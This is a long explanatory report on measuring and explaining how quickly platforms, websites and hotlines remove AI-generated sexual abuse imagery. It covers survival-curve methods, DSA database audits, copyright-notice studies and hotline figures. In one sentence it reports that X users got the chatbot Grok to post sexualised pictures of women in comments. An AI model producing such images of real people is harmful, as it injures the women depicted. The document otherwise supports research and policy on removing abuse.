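# Time to takedown for viral synthetic abuse: how it is measured and what drives it

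## What viral synthetic abuse is and how it comes to be removed

Synthetic abuse is content generated or altered with AI that harms the person it depicts or the people it deceives. The best-known form is the sexual deepfake, a fake nude or sexual image or video of a real person. Synthetic abuse goes viral when recommendation software and other users spread it to far more people than the original poster could reach alone. Platforms can take it down, usually after somebody complains, and "time to takedown" generally means the delay before they do. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, enacted in May 2025, has given platforms 48 hours from a report since 19 May 2026.

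### The kinds of synthetic abuse

Sexual deepfakes of adults are a type of non-consensual intimate image (NCII), a sexual or nude image, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without the depicted person's consent. Many people still call the synthetic ones "deepfake pornography", a phrase activists reject because "pornography" implies consent (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated such images of them, a figure that excludes people who never found out.

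A sexual image of a child is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether a camera or a model produced it. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The researchers modelled this figure by scaling up household surveys of about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each country.

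Fraudsters and political operatives use the same technology to impersonate people. In the Arup case of 2024, a finance employee authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call on which every other participant was a synthetic avatar. Political fakes have had less effect than many people feared. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a major national election in 2024. The closest counterexample was an audio recording that surfaced just before Slovakia's vote in September 2023.

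Most of the evidence on removal times concerns sexual images of adults and children. One reason is that a cloned voice on a telephone call leaves no post to take down. Another is that journalists can reduce the harm of a political fake by exposing it, but a sexual image can keep harming the person in it even after everyone knows it is synthetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about CSAM. This lasting harm is the main argument for removing such images instead of labelling them.

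### What cheap image generation changed

The first deepfakes, which Reddit users made of celebrities in late 2017, took technical skill and often looked unconvincing. Ding and colleagues describe how making them became easier, first with open models that hobbyists could adapt and then with "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude within minutes. In the winter of 2025–26, X users didn't even need an app, because they could get the chatbot Grok to post sexualised pictures of women in the comments.

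Cheap tools widened the range of targets from celebrities to include classmates and colleagues. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 in which students made sexual images of other students.

Counts from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds CSAM and seeks its removal, also rise steeply but unevenly. Raza reports that its analysts assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. For images, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the IWF's figures as 4,512 in all of 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026. Yet images and videos together rose by only 14 per cent in 2025, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). If the categories match, the count of still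 images must have fallen that year. These counts depend partly on where analysts look, as well as on what people make.

The low cost of generating images affects removal mainly because software can recognise an image that somebody has already reported, but a generator can produce any number of new images that nobody has reported yet.

### One image, from posting to search results

A university student's former classmate might run her profile photo through a nudify app and post the result on a large social media platform. The platform may compare each upload with a list of hashes, short codes computed from previously reported images. A new fake matches nothing on the list, so it gets posted. If the classmate shared it in a closed group chat instead, moderators and outsiders might never see it. In the South Korean school cases of August 2024, which involved more than 500 schools, the images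 spread mainly through encrypted messaging, according to Raza.

Recommendation software then shows the post to people who do not follow the classmate, and some of them reshare it. Resharing among acquaintances can hurt most. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), a 23-year-old student under the pseudonym Riya describes how faked sexual images of her spread from student networks to friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to quit her studies. Each reshare also delays removal, because it adds another place where someone has to find the image.

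**Discovery.** Detection software or a hotline analyst may find the post, but more often, it seems, the person depicted has to find it. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett walked through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. They concluded that the process leaves depicted people to search for, track and report the content on every service it has reached. They warn that searching can backfire, because a platform or search engine may treat the searches as a sign of interest and show the image to more people. The person depicted may also never learn that the image exists, in which case this step has no natural end.

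**Report.** Once the student has found the image, she has to ask the company showing it to stop. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) examines how people in her position report abuse. As its title suggests, the platform hosts the abuse, controls the evidence and rules on the complaint. She can lose time if she has no account, if none of the categories on the form fits, or if she has to guess which of two forms will get a quicker answer.

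Hotlines and helplines outside the platform take reports from the public, advise the person affected and press companies for removal. If the student were under 18 and in Britain, she could use Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the children's helpline Childline. IWF analysts check whether each image meets the legal threshold for CSAM. If it does, they seek its removal and try to block further sharing. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake. In 268 such reports, the imagery met the threshold. Hotline analysts have expertise and contacts that a teenager lacks, but their assessment adds a step before the platform acts.

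**Review.** The platform's moderators, its software or both must now decide whether to remove the picture. It shows a nude woman, but not whether she consented or whether the person complaining is the person depicted. The queue is also long. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), trust-and-safety professionals, who deal with harmful content and conduct online, describe generative AI as a strain on review systems that were already short of resources. This evidence comes from interviews and does not measure how many hours are lost.

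Meanwhile, the image may well stay up. Harlan and colleagues found that TikTok and X told people who reported a post that it would disappear from their own feeds but remain visible to everyone else, and that none of the seven services gave a clear timeline for a decision. Their walkthrough ended in the month the 48-hour rule took effect, so some of this may have changed since.

If the reviewers uphold the complaint, the platform deletes the post. However, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three websites that carry sexual deepfakes from November 2024 to September 2025 and found no evidence of takedowns. When a site doesn't remove material, the remaining option is to press its host, the company whose servers or network services keep the site online. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, closed in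 May 2025 after announcing that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Because a host that withdraws service takes down the whole site, this approach is poorly suited to removing one picture from a general-purpose platform.

Deleting one post leaves its reshares on the same service. The platform can hash the deleted image and search for identical files, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires it to make reasonable efforts to remove. But the classmate still has the source photo and the app. A new fake made from the same photo is a different file, and if the hash does not match it, the student has to start again from discovery. In interviews by the Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA) and the campaign group Equality Now, every survivor of online sexual abuse had suffered repeated reposting. People who agree to such interviews may have had worse experiences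 than most, but a measurement that stops at the first deletion would miss the reposts they suffered.

When a copy appears on a second platform, it goes through a separate reporting form and separate reviewers, who don't know about the first decision unless the two companies share a hash list. Whole communities can also move. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and MrDeepfakes closed, the posting of sexual deepfakes on the three websites they studied stayed at or above the level expected from activity in other pornographic sections. On one site the rise had begun before either event, so the closure cannot explain all of it. Their data also end well before the 48-hour rule took effect.

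**Search results.** Search engines help people find the post, though they don't host it as a platform does. Ding and colleagues cite an independent researcher's test of 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures, in which nearly every search that paired a name with the word "deepfake" returned a site for sexual deepfakes on the first page. The student can ask the search engine to deindex a page, which removes it from the results but leaves it online. This takes another request and another review, but it may be the only remedy available to her if the site ignores her.

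Regulators are not part of this sequence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the 48-hour rule. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, and it has sent formal information notices to two of the three websites in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study. Neither regulator deletes the student's image, and they affect her delay mostly through the procedures that platforms set up before she files anything.

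### Why removal is worth measuring

Removing an image stops more people from seeing it at that address or saving it from there, but it cannot undo earlier views or delete copies already saved on people's phones. This helps a good deal when the harm depends on who sees the image. Much of Riya's trouble came through her parents and fellow students, and removal before the images reached them would probably have spared her some of it. Harlan and colleagues call swift removal the most urgent priority of people in this position. UNICEF wants companies to prevent AI-made CSAM from circulating, and to detect it well enough to remove it "immediately – not days after a report".

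Time to takedown serves as a rough proxy for exposure because outsiders can check whether a public post is still up, but can rarely count how many people saved an image or forwarded it privately. The proxy is rough because an hour at the top of thousands of feeds does far more damage than an hour in an inactive forum thread.

Timing each step separately also shows where the delay arose. Suppose the student's image was online for three weeks before she found it and for one day after she reported it. Faster reviewers could have removed it at most a day sooner. A deadline that starts with her report would not have shortened the three weeks it took her to find the image.

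## How time to takedown is defined and calculated

The life of an abusive post has two parts. Detection delay runs from posting until the platform finds the content or receives a report of it. Response time runs from that moment until the platform removes it. Together they make up the time online:

time online = detection delay + response time

The student's image was up for three weeks before she found it and for one day after she reported it. It was online for 22 days in total, but the platform could truthfully publish a response time of one day.

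Published figures show a similar gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report how quickly they act on notices and to send their individual moderation decisions to a public database. For 2024, most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action. But in the database, Truong, Kim and colleagues found delays of days to months between posting and removal (*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, 2025). They infer that much of the delay came before anyone flagged the content. This is probably right, though the two sets of figures cover different items, since the published medians are not specific to illegal content.

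The identity holds for each item and for averages over the same items, but it fails for medians, which platforms usually publish, so readers can't add two published medians to find how long content stays up. Suppose a platform finds three images after 0, 10 and 20 days and removes them 20, 0 and 1 days later. The median detection delay is 10 days and the median response time is 1 day, which add up to 11 days, but the median time online is 20 days.

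Response time also depends on which events start and stop the clock. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for trust-and-safety staff, distinguishes response time from review time, usually the time one reviewer spends on one decision. A review can take two minutes after the report has spent five days in a queue. The guide also warns that end times may change, because a platform can reopen a closed case. If a moderator rejects a report on day 1 and a colleague reverses the decision on day 9, the platform answered in one day but took nine to remove the image. Hiding a post from the person who reported it, or blocking it in one country, shouldn't stop the clock either, because other people can still see it.

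### What counts as one item

Suppose a woman reports four links to the same fake image. The platform deletes three within a day and the fourth after 30 days. A count by link shows 75 per cent removed within 48 hours, with a median response time of one day. If all known copies are counted as one image, removal took 30 days. If somebody reposts the image on day 40 and the platform deletes it on day 45, the count by link gains one more item with a time online of five days, but the image was up for 35 of the 45 days after the woman's first report.

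Counting by link works for checking whether a platform handled each report in time. Counting by image or by person measures the harm more closely, but it requires recognising copies, which outsiders often can't do. The same person can also go through several removals because of reposts. Medical statisticians handle repeated infections by estimating the average number per patient up to each date, counting patients only while they are under observation. A study of takedowns could estimate reposts per person in the same way.

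The unit also determines whose case carries most weight. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked web addresses listed in copyright notices about intimate images. A single notice could list from one to 1,000 addresses, but the study checked at most 50 per notice, which limits the influence of the longest lists. Even so, its non-commercial cases, meaning images that people had made for private use or that someone had recorded illegally, came from only 50 notices. The share of those addresses still live fell from 95 to 64 per cent between the fifth and sixth days. Such a sudden drop may come from a few sites clearing many pages at once, in which case it is a poor guide to what a typical person can expect.

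### Survival curves and censored items

Some images will still be up when a study ends, so nobody knows their total time online. Others drop out of view earlier, perhaps because the account that posted them goes private. Statisticians call such items censored. Leaving them out makes removal look faster than it was, because the images that stay up longest are the most likely to outlast the study. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated data with a true median of 25. Dropping the censored cases gave a median of 22.1, while the standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, gave 25.1.

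The Kaplan-Meier estimate produces a survival curve, which gives the share of items still online at each time after the clock starts. The curve begins at 1. On each day with a removal, the researcher takes the items that were online and under observation just before, works out what fraction of them survived the day, and multiplies the curve's previous value by that fraction. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the method for cancer research. In symbols:

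S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of items under observation just before day tⱼ, and dⱼ is the number that came down that day.

Suppose a researcher follows ten reported images for a week. The platform removes two on day 1, one on day 2 and one on day 5. The researcher loses track of one image on day 3, and the other five are still up on day 7.

| Day | Images under observation just before | Removed that day | Fraction surviving the day | Estimated share still online |
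|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.58 |

The image that dropped out on day 3 counts towards the first two steps and then leaves the calculation, so the last step starts from six images instead of seven. The median is the time when the curve falls to 0.50. This curve stops at 0.58, so the researcher can say only that the estimated median is more than seven days.

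The four removed images came down after an average of 2.25 days, but this understates how long images stayed online because it leaves out the other six. Treating those six as removed when the researcher last saw them raises the average to 4.7 days, which is still too low. The area under the survival curve gives a fairer summary. By that measure, an image spent an average of about 5.1 of its first seven days online. The sample of ten images is also very small, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval around the final survival estimate of 0.58 runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.90.

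The method assumes that censored items would have come down at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful in takedown studies. An uploader who makes an account private may be hiding the image from moderators while friends can still see it. Recalculating the curve for the two extreme cases can show how much this matters. If the missing image came down on day 3, the curve ends at 0.50 and the median is five days. If it stayed up all week, the curve ends at 0.60 and there is still no median.

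Uploaders sometimes delete their own posts before the platform acts. This makes no difference to a study of exposure, because the image is gone either way. But in a study of the platform's performance, an uploader's deletion is a competing event, and treating it as ordinary censoring exaggerates how much the platform removes. In the example, if the uploader deleted the missing image, the share of images the platform removed by day 5 is 0.40, but one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate gives 0.42. The error can be far larger. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem-cell transplants in which the same mistake raised the estimated five-year probability of relapse from 0.316 to 0.515.

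**Left truncation** occurs when a study starts watching too late to include images that were removed quickly. If a researcher collects links that are still live two weeks after they were reported, the sample excludes every image removed in those two weeks, so removal looks slower than it was. Researchers can correct for this by counting each image in the calculation only from the day they began watching it. In simulations by Alligon and colleagues, ignoring left truncation raised the estimated median from 24.4 to 31.3, when the true value was 25.

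Qiwei and colleagues began their daily checks with notices that were up to four weeks old, and they describe correcting for left truncation. But an old notice still lists the addresses that went dead before the first check. Clark and colleagues would call this left censoring, because the researcher knows only that these pages came down before that check. An analysis that drops them loses some of the quickest removals.

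### The exponential model

Researchers can compress a whole survival curve into one number by fitting an exponential model:

P(t) = exp(−t/τ)

P(t) is the share of items still online after time t, and τ (tau) is the average time online. The model assumes a constant chance of removal, so an image that has been up for a year is as likely to come down today as one posted this morning. The half-life, the time by which half the items have been removed, is τ × ln 2, or about 0.69τ. In some simulations of how illegal content spreads, Truong and colleagues set τ to 2.89 days, which gives a half-life of two days. At that rate, 9 per cent of items are still up after a week and about three in 100,000 after 30 days.

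Truong and colleagues found that exponential curves matched the database reasonably well at short delays but underestimated how many removals took a long time. For this reason, they call their estimates of τ "optimistic summaries".

Long tails can arise from mixing easy cases with hard ones. If 90 per cent of images come down after an average of two days because people report them, and the other 10 per cent stay up in obscure parts of the platform for an average of 200 days, half of all the images are gone within 1.6 days. An exponential model with that half-life has a τ of 2.3 days. A regulator relying on that model would expect about three images in a million to remain after 30 days, when in fact 8.6 per cent remain and the true average time online is 21.8 days.

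### Three sources of data and their biases

**Platform records.** Platforms know when a user posted an image, when they received a report and when they acted, so they could in principle measure all three clocks from their records. The EU database gives outsiders the dates of posting and removal but not of detection or notice. Truong and colleagues want platforms to add the missing dates.

The dates that platforms do supply can mislead. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined 353 million entries from eight social media platforms over the database's first 100 days. They point out that the "creation date" can mean the day a user posted the content or the day the user opened the account. A platform that suspends a five-year-old account over an image posted that morning could record a delay of five years. X reported a delay of zero days for every item and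 no automated detection, which Trujillo and colleagues consider very implausible. Truong and colleagues left X out of their audit, along with 2,949 TikTok entries with a creation date of 1 January 2000.

In more than 99 per cent of entries, the platform gives its own rules as the reason for its decision. Truong and colleagues counted only entries where the reason was illegality, so the delays they report leave out any intimate image that a platform removed under its nudity rules.

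A more basic problem is that the database lists only content that a platform has acted on. A sample limited to items removed by a certain date is right-truncated, so it over-represents short delays. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* illustrates this with people who had died of Covid-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that sample who fell ill on 20 March must have died within 16 days, even if other people who fell ill that day survived longer.

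The same effect probably explains much of a result in the EU data. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million entries from ten days in November 2023, more than half of them from Google Shopping. Platforms took an average of 457.9 days to act on content posted before the database opened on 25 September, and 3.9 days on content posted afterwards. Kaushal and colleagues suggest that moderation had sped up, perhaps as platforms prepared for the DSA. But the sample ended on 28 November, so the delay for newer content could not exceed about 64 days, while older content had been up for about eight weeks or more when platforms acted on it. The averages would have differed widely even if no platform had changed its speed.

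**Outside monitoring.** Researchers can check public pages themselves instead of relying on platforms' own reports. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) used data from daily checks of Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers. It treated the last sighting of a post as the end of its time online, which understates that time by up to a day. Posts that appeared and vanished between two checks might never enter the data, which makes removal look slower. An error of a day matters little for posts that stay up for months, but it is serious in a test of a 48-hour deadline. The data also did not show whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post.

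Qiwei and colleagues counted a page as removed if the site returned an error or redirected the visitor, but a site can redirect visitors to a new page that shows the same image. It is also unclear when the measured time should start, because many of the notices went to Google, which passed them to the public archive where the researchers found them. Some people may have complained to the website weeks earlier, which would make the true wait longer than the measured one. Others may never have contacted the website, in which case the figure for websites does not measure a response to a report.

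**Test reports.** A researcher who posts an image and then reports it knows exactly when each happened. The researcher can also send the same kind of image through different reporting forms, as one team has done on X. Of the three methods, this one measures response time most cleanly, and only this one can show whether the form itself caused a difference. It cannot measure detection delay in ordinary use, since the researcher knows where the image is from the start. Truong and colleagues regard experiments with harmful or illegal content as ethically impermissible, so testers need images that harm nobody, and probably accounts with few followers. A platform may treat such a post differently from one that is spreading fast and drawing many complaints.

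All three sources omit content that nobody finds. Suppose a platform hosts 100 abusive images, finds 40 of them and removes each one two days after it was posted. The average time online in its records would be two days, but a survival curve for all 100 images would level off at 0.60 and never reach a median. Drawing that curve would require a random sample of everything on the platform and someone to judge which items are abusive.

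Better detection can make the records look worse. If the platform improves its software and finds ten of the hidden images after 300 days, the average time online in its records rises from 2 days to about 62, although fewer abusive images remain on the site.

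## How long abusive content stays online

No large dataset measures removal times for synthetic abuse separately. The best figures cover wider groups of content: posts that social media platforms removed as illegal, web pages reported in copyright notices, and CSAM that hotlines traced to a host. Each group probably includes some AI-made images, but nobody knows how many. Average removal times range from under two days for CSAM in countries with a hotline to more than nine months for illegal content on YouTube.

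### From posting to removal on five platforms

Truong and colleagues took the 2024 entries in the EU's transparency database in which a platform gave illegality as its reason for acting, and counted the days from posting to removal. They ignored a separate box that platforms can tick to show that content which broke their own rules was also illegal, because platforms use it so unevenly. They left out LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had filed too few illegal-content entries to analyse, and they also left out X. The remaining five platforms had filed 512,569 entries, about 80 per cent of them from YouTube.

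The researchers fitted an exponential model to each platform's delays. If items stay online for an average of τ days, the model puts the share removed within 48 hours of posting at 1 − exp(−2/τ). For TikTok, where the average is six days, this is 1 − exp(−2/6), or 28 per cent. The last two columns of the table are estimates from this model, not counts of entries.

| Platform | Entries | Fitted average time online | Removed within 48 hours of posting | Still online after 30 days |
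|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 28% | 0.7% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 6% | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 2% | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 1% | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 0.7% | 90% |

These shares cover only content that the platform eventually removed. TikTok's 0.7 per cent is probably too low, because the model underestimates long delays. The 48 hours run from posting, so the table doesn't show how often a platform would meet a deadline that starts when someone reports the content.

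YouTube's long average has little to do with intimate images, because none of its entries fall under NCII. Copyright complaints make up 92 per cent of the entries and average 276 days. Privacy complaints average 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. The count starts when a video is posted, so a 2018 video reported in 2024 adds about six years even if YouTube removed it within an hour of the complaint. Few of the videos in these privacy complaints can be deepfakes, which barely existed in 2018.

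TikTok's entries are more useful because TikTok sorts them by type of abuse. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat did not classify theirs well enough for a breakdown.

| Type of illegal content on TikTok | Entries | Fitted average time online | Removed within 48 hours of posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child endangerment | 11,881 | 1 day | 86% |
| Harassment | 4,853 | 4 days | 39% |
| CSAM | 1,249 | 5 days | 33% |
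| Defamation | 1,225 | 5 days | 33% |
| NCII | 12,271 | 6 days | 28% |
| Privacy violation | 14,174 | 8 days | 22% |
| Fraud | 4,922 | 54 days | 4% |

The six-day figure for NCII is the database's closest measure of how long sexual deepfakes stay online, although it mixes real images with synthetic ones. It probably overstates how long a typical intimate image stays on TikTok before removal. TikTok has stated that it removes content under its own rules when it acts on its own initiative, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which uses data from the second half of 2025. If TikTok did the same in 2024, nearly all of the 12,271 entries began with an outside complaint, and the images its software caught at upload are missing. The figure may still be a fair guide for someone like the student, whose image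 got past the software and who had to find it herself.

**Fraud and impersonation.** By the fitted model, half of fraudulent posts on TikTok were still online after 37 days, compared with about four days for non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Truong and colleagues suggest this is because some violations need more investigation than others. Late discovery may matter just as much, because software can recognise nudity, but a deepfake of a celebrity recommending an investment looks like any other advertisement until somebody checks the claim or loses money.

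The 54-day average covers all scams, whether or not they used AI. TikTok's breakdown has no separate category for impersonation, so a fake video of a politician or a company director could count as fraud (54 days on average), defamation (five days) or a privacy violation (eight days). There is therefore no usable removal time for impersonation deepfakes as a group.

### Why platforms report much faster times

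Most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours for 2024. In Germany and Austria, platforms reported removing 80 per cent of illegal content within 24 hours in 2022. Neither figure includes detection delay. If Facebook had answered every notice in exactly one day, 30 days of its 31-day average would have passed before anyone complained.

A median can also hide many slow cases. If a platform takes an hour to respond to each of 51 notices and a year to respond to each of another 49, its median response time is one hour, but its average is about six months.

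The reported medians also cover only a small part of what platforms remove. Facebook filed about 184 million entries in the database in the second half of 2025, and about one in a thousand (186,213) resulted from notices of illegal content sent by ordinary users and organisations.

An outside test casts some doubt on the fast medians. *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, published by the anti-hate network INACH, found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content that ordinary users had reported through its legal notice form. That is longer than the average total time online for Facebook content in the 2024 data. Hate speech can be harder to judge than a nude image, so the 41 days may not apply to sexual deepfakes. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that nearly all of Facebook's delay comes before the complaint.

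In the same test, TikTok assessed notices in a median of half an hour but left nearly 80 per cent of the content up. A platform can therefore report a short response time even if it rejects most complaints.

### What newer analyses of the database found

Trujillo and colleagues examined all 630 million entries that eight platforms filed in the database in the second half of 2025. Their analysis shows how far researchers can trust the database, but not whether TikTok's six-day delay for NCII has changed, because it did not break delays down by type of illegal content.

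Pinterest had the longest delays, with a median of 372 days between posting and decision. It also filed about two entries per EU user, twice as many as TikTok, which came second. When Pinterest removes an image, it may also remove copies that users saved years earlier. That would fit with earlier work. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing of Pinterest's decisions had little to do with when users had posted the content. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a long median could partly reflect thorough removal of old copies.

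Searching the database for its synthetic media label is not a reliable way to find synthetic abuse, because X and TikTok used the label so differently. X applied it to almost all of its roughly 218,000 entries and marked only a few dozen as text, although X is largely a service for short written posts. TikTok, whose entries were otherwise the most complete, never used the label.

X has also continued to report implausible same-day dates. Tessa and colleagues found them again in 2024, and they still appeared in the second half of 2025, two years after the database opened.

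Platforms file some entries late. TikTok filed none on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay between making a decision and filing the entry was 17.6 days, compared with 30.9 days for X. These delays do not lengthen the measured time online, because each entry includes its own dates, but anyone who downloads the data too soon will miss recent removals.

A more serious problem is that the database disagrees with the reports that the same platforms publish. The two should describe the same actions, yet Trujillo and colleagues found gaps of several orders of magnitude:

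| Platform and type of action, second half of 2025 | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, after ordinary notices | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X, after ordinary notices | none | 388,095 |
| YouTube, on its own initiative (excluding advertisements) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

The researchers could not tell which source was right. Platforms may count differently, interpret the rules differently, or make mistakes. If a platform's entries cover only a small and untypical part of what it removes, the average time online can be accurate for those entries but misleading about the platform as a whole.

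It is also hard to learn how platforms found the content. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entry as fully automated. Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers" before the EU had established that role, which gives expert organisations' reports priority under the DSA. Most entries also reveal little about the content itself. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories, but according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), most of their submissions cite only a breach of their terms.

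Tessa and colleagues analysed 1.58 billion entries from March to October 2024, covering all kinds of violation, and found that Facebook took some actions with a consistent lag of one month. They suggest that Facebook may review content in batches or run a scheduled automatic process. The lag is close to Facebook's 31-day average for illegal content, but this may be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different sets of entries. If a monthly schedule does cause some of the delay, Facebook could shorten it without hiring more reviewers or improving its detection.

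### Web pages in copyright notices

The DSA data cover large platforms, but many intimate images end up on websites that have little reason to remove them. The most detailed figures for these websites come from Qiwei and colleagues, who spent August and September 2024 following pages that people had reported under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This 1998 US law requires websites to remove material when a copyright holder sends a valid notice. It was never meant for sexual abuse, but in 2024 it was one of the few laws that could oblige an American website to take down an intimate image.

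The researchers searched Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, for terms such as "revenge porn" and "sextortion". They used GPT-4 to discard irrelevant notices and sort the rest. The lead author checked samples of 50 and found that GPT-4 had judged relevance correctly in 49 cases and sorted all 50 correctly. The final set held 1,564 notices listing 70,502 addresses. The paper also gives a total of 2,014 notices, which does not match its breakdown.

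Of the 1,564 notices, 1,514 were commercial. Most of these came from performers or their representatives trying to remove pirated copies of material the performers sold on sites such as OnlyFans. The other 50 concerned private images or illegal recordings, so the overall results mainly describe how websites treat pirated pornography.

Websites removed 4 per cent of the pages within 48 hours of the notice. After 61 days, about 53 per cent were still up, so the study could not give a median takedown time. Over the two months, roughly 1 per cent of the remaining pages came down each day on average. At that rate, about 74 of every 100 reported pages would still be online after a month.

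The non-commercial pages fared somewhat better, with 39 per cent still up after 50 days, although this figure rests on only 269 removals.

The researchers checked pages for about four weeks, on notices that were up to four weeks old at the start, and combined the results into one survival curve, so no single page was observed for all 61 days. The end of the curve therefore depends on pages from the oldest notices. If websites had treated those notices unusually well or badly, the 53 per cent figure would be inaccurate, but the low share removed in the first 48 hours would not change much.

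Google acted faster than the websites. Its median time to deindex a page was 11.7 days according to the paper's abstract and 11.37 days according to the results section. The share of pages deindexed within 48 hours is 11.7 per cent in the introduction and 10.32 per cent in the results. Since 11.7 appears both as a number of days and as a percentage, one of them may be a copying error. By either percentage, nearly nine in ten pages could still appear in search results two days after the notice.

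By day 61, Google had removed almost every page from its search results. In the first week, it removed 87 per cent of the pages in non-commercial notices, compared with 31 per cent for commercial ones. Google may have prioritised private images, although it is hard to be sure with only 50 notices. A search for the depicted person's name may therefore stop leading to the image within days, even if the page stays up for months.

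**Small websites.** To see where private images appeared, Qiwei and colleagues looked at non-commercial notices from the previous two years, which named 3,521 websites. Thirteen sites ranked in the top 20 both by number of notices and by number of pages. All but one fell outside the country's 2,500 most visited sites, but even the least visited of them drew about 1.6 million visits a month, and the busiest drew more than 55 million.

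Ten of the 13 sites offered a way to request removal under the DMCA, but a form doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the requests. Most of these sites display grids or timelines of nude women, so the reported images help attract visitors. A small site may lose traffic by complying and face little pressure if it refuses, unlike a large platform with advertisers and a public reputation to protect. Some sites also operate outside the United States, where a notice under American copyright law has little force.

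These are good reasons to expect small sites to be slower, but the study did not compare removal times by site size. It showed only that small sites dominate the notices, and the notices may exaggerate that dominance. Many people turn to a search engine after a website has ignored them, so notices to Google over-represent such websites. Somebody whose image is on Instagram can use Instagram's own reporting form and may never send a notice that reaches the archive.

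The study provides little direct evidence on deepfakes because its data mostly predate their widespread use. Copyright also generally belongs to whoever made an image, and the person in a deepfake did not make it. Qiwei and colleagues still found a small number of notices about deepfakes, which they take as a sign that people will try any available reporting form, whether or not it fits their case. The websites' behaviour is still relevant to deepfakes, since a site that ignores a performer with a valid copyright claim and a lawyer is unlikely to act faster for a student who has neither.

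### Child abuse hotlines

Hotlines have been removing CSAM for much longer than platforms have dealt with deepfakes. They also have two advantages over most people who report an adult's image: CSAM is illegal in most countries, and trained analysts have already assessed the material. These conditions should favor fast removal everywhere.

INHOPE, a network of 57 hotlines in 52 countries, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that 10 per cent of web addresses came down within one day, 21 per cent within two to seven days, and 69 per cent after more than a week. Yet the hotlines had informed the hosting company about 76 per cent of addresses within a day, so much of the delay arose after the host knew about the material. The usual explanation for social media is the opposite, because most of the delay there seems to come before anybody complains.

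INHOPE warns that its members enter takedown times by hand and treat the task as a low priority, so actual removal may be faster than reported.

*Opening from the Executive Director* (Woolfe, 2026) gives a comparison much more flattering to the network. It reports that CSAM stays online for an average of 1.4 days in countries with a member hotline and 41 days elsewhere. Local hotline staff speak the language, know the law and have contacts at the hosting companies, so they probably do speed up removal. But countries with hotlines also tend to have cooperative hosts and police, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

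The 1.4-day average is also hard to reconcile with the 69 per cent. At most one address in five can take longer than a week, because any more would push the average above 1.4 days. The Netherlands, Romania and the United States all have member hotlines, and together they hosted 61 per cent of confirmed CSAM in 2025. Even if every address in the rest of the world had taken more than a week, the share taking that long worldwide could not have exceeded about 51 per cent. The two figures must therefore cover different sets of addresses or measure removal time differently. The breakdown by days is safer to quote, since INHOPE at least explains where it comes from.

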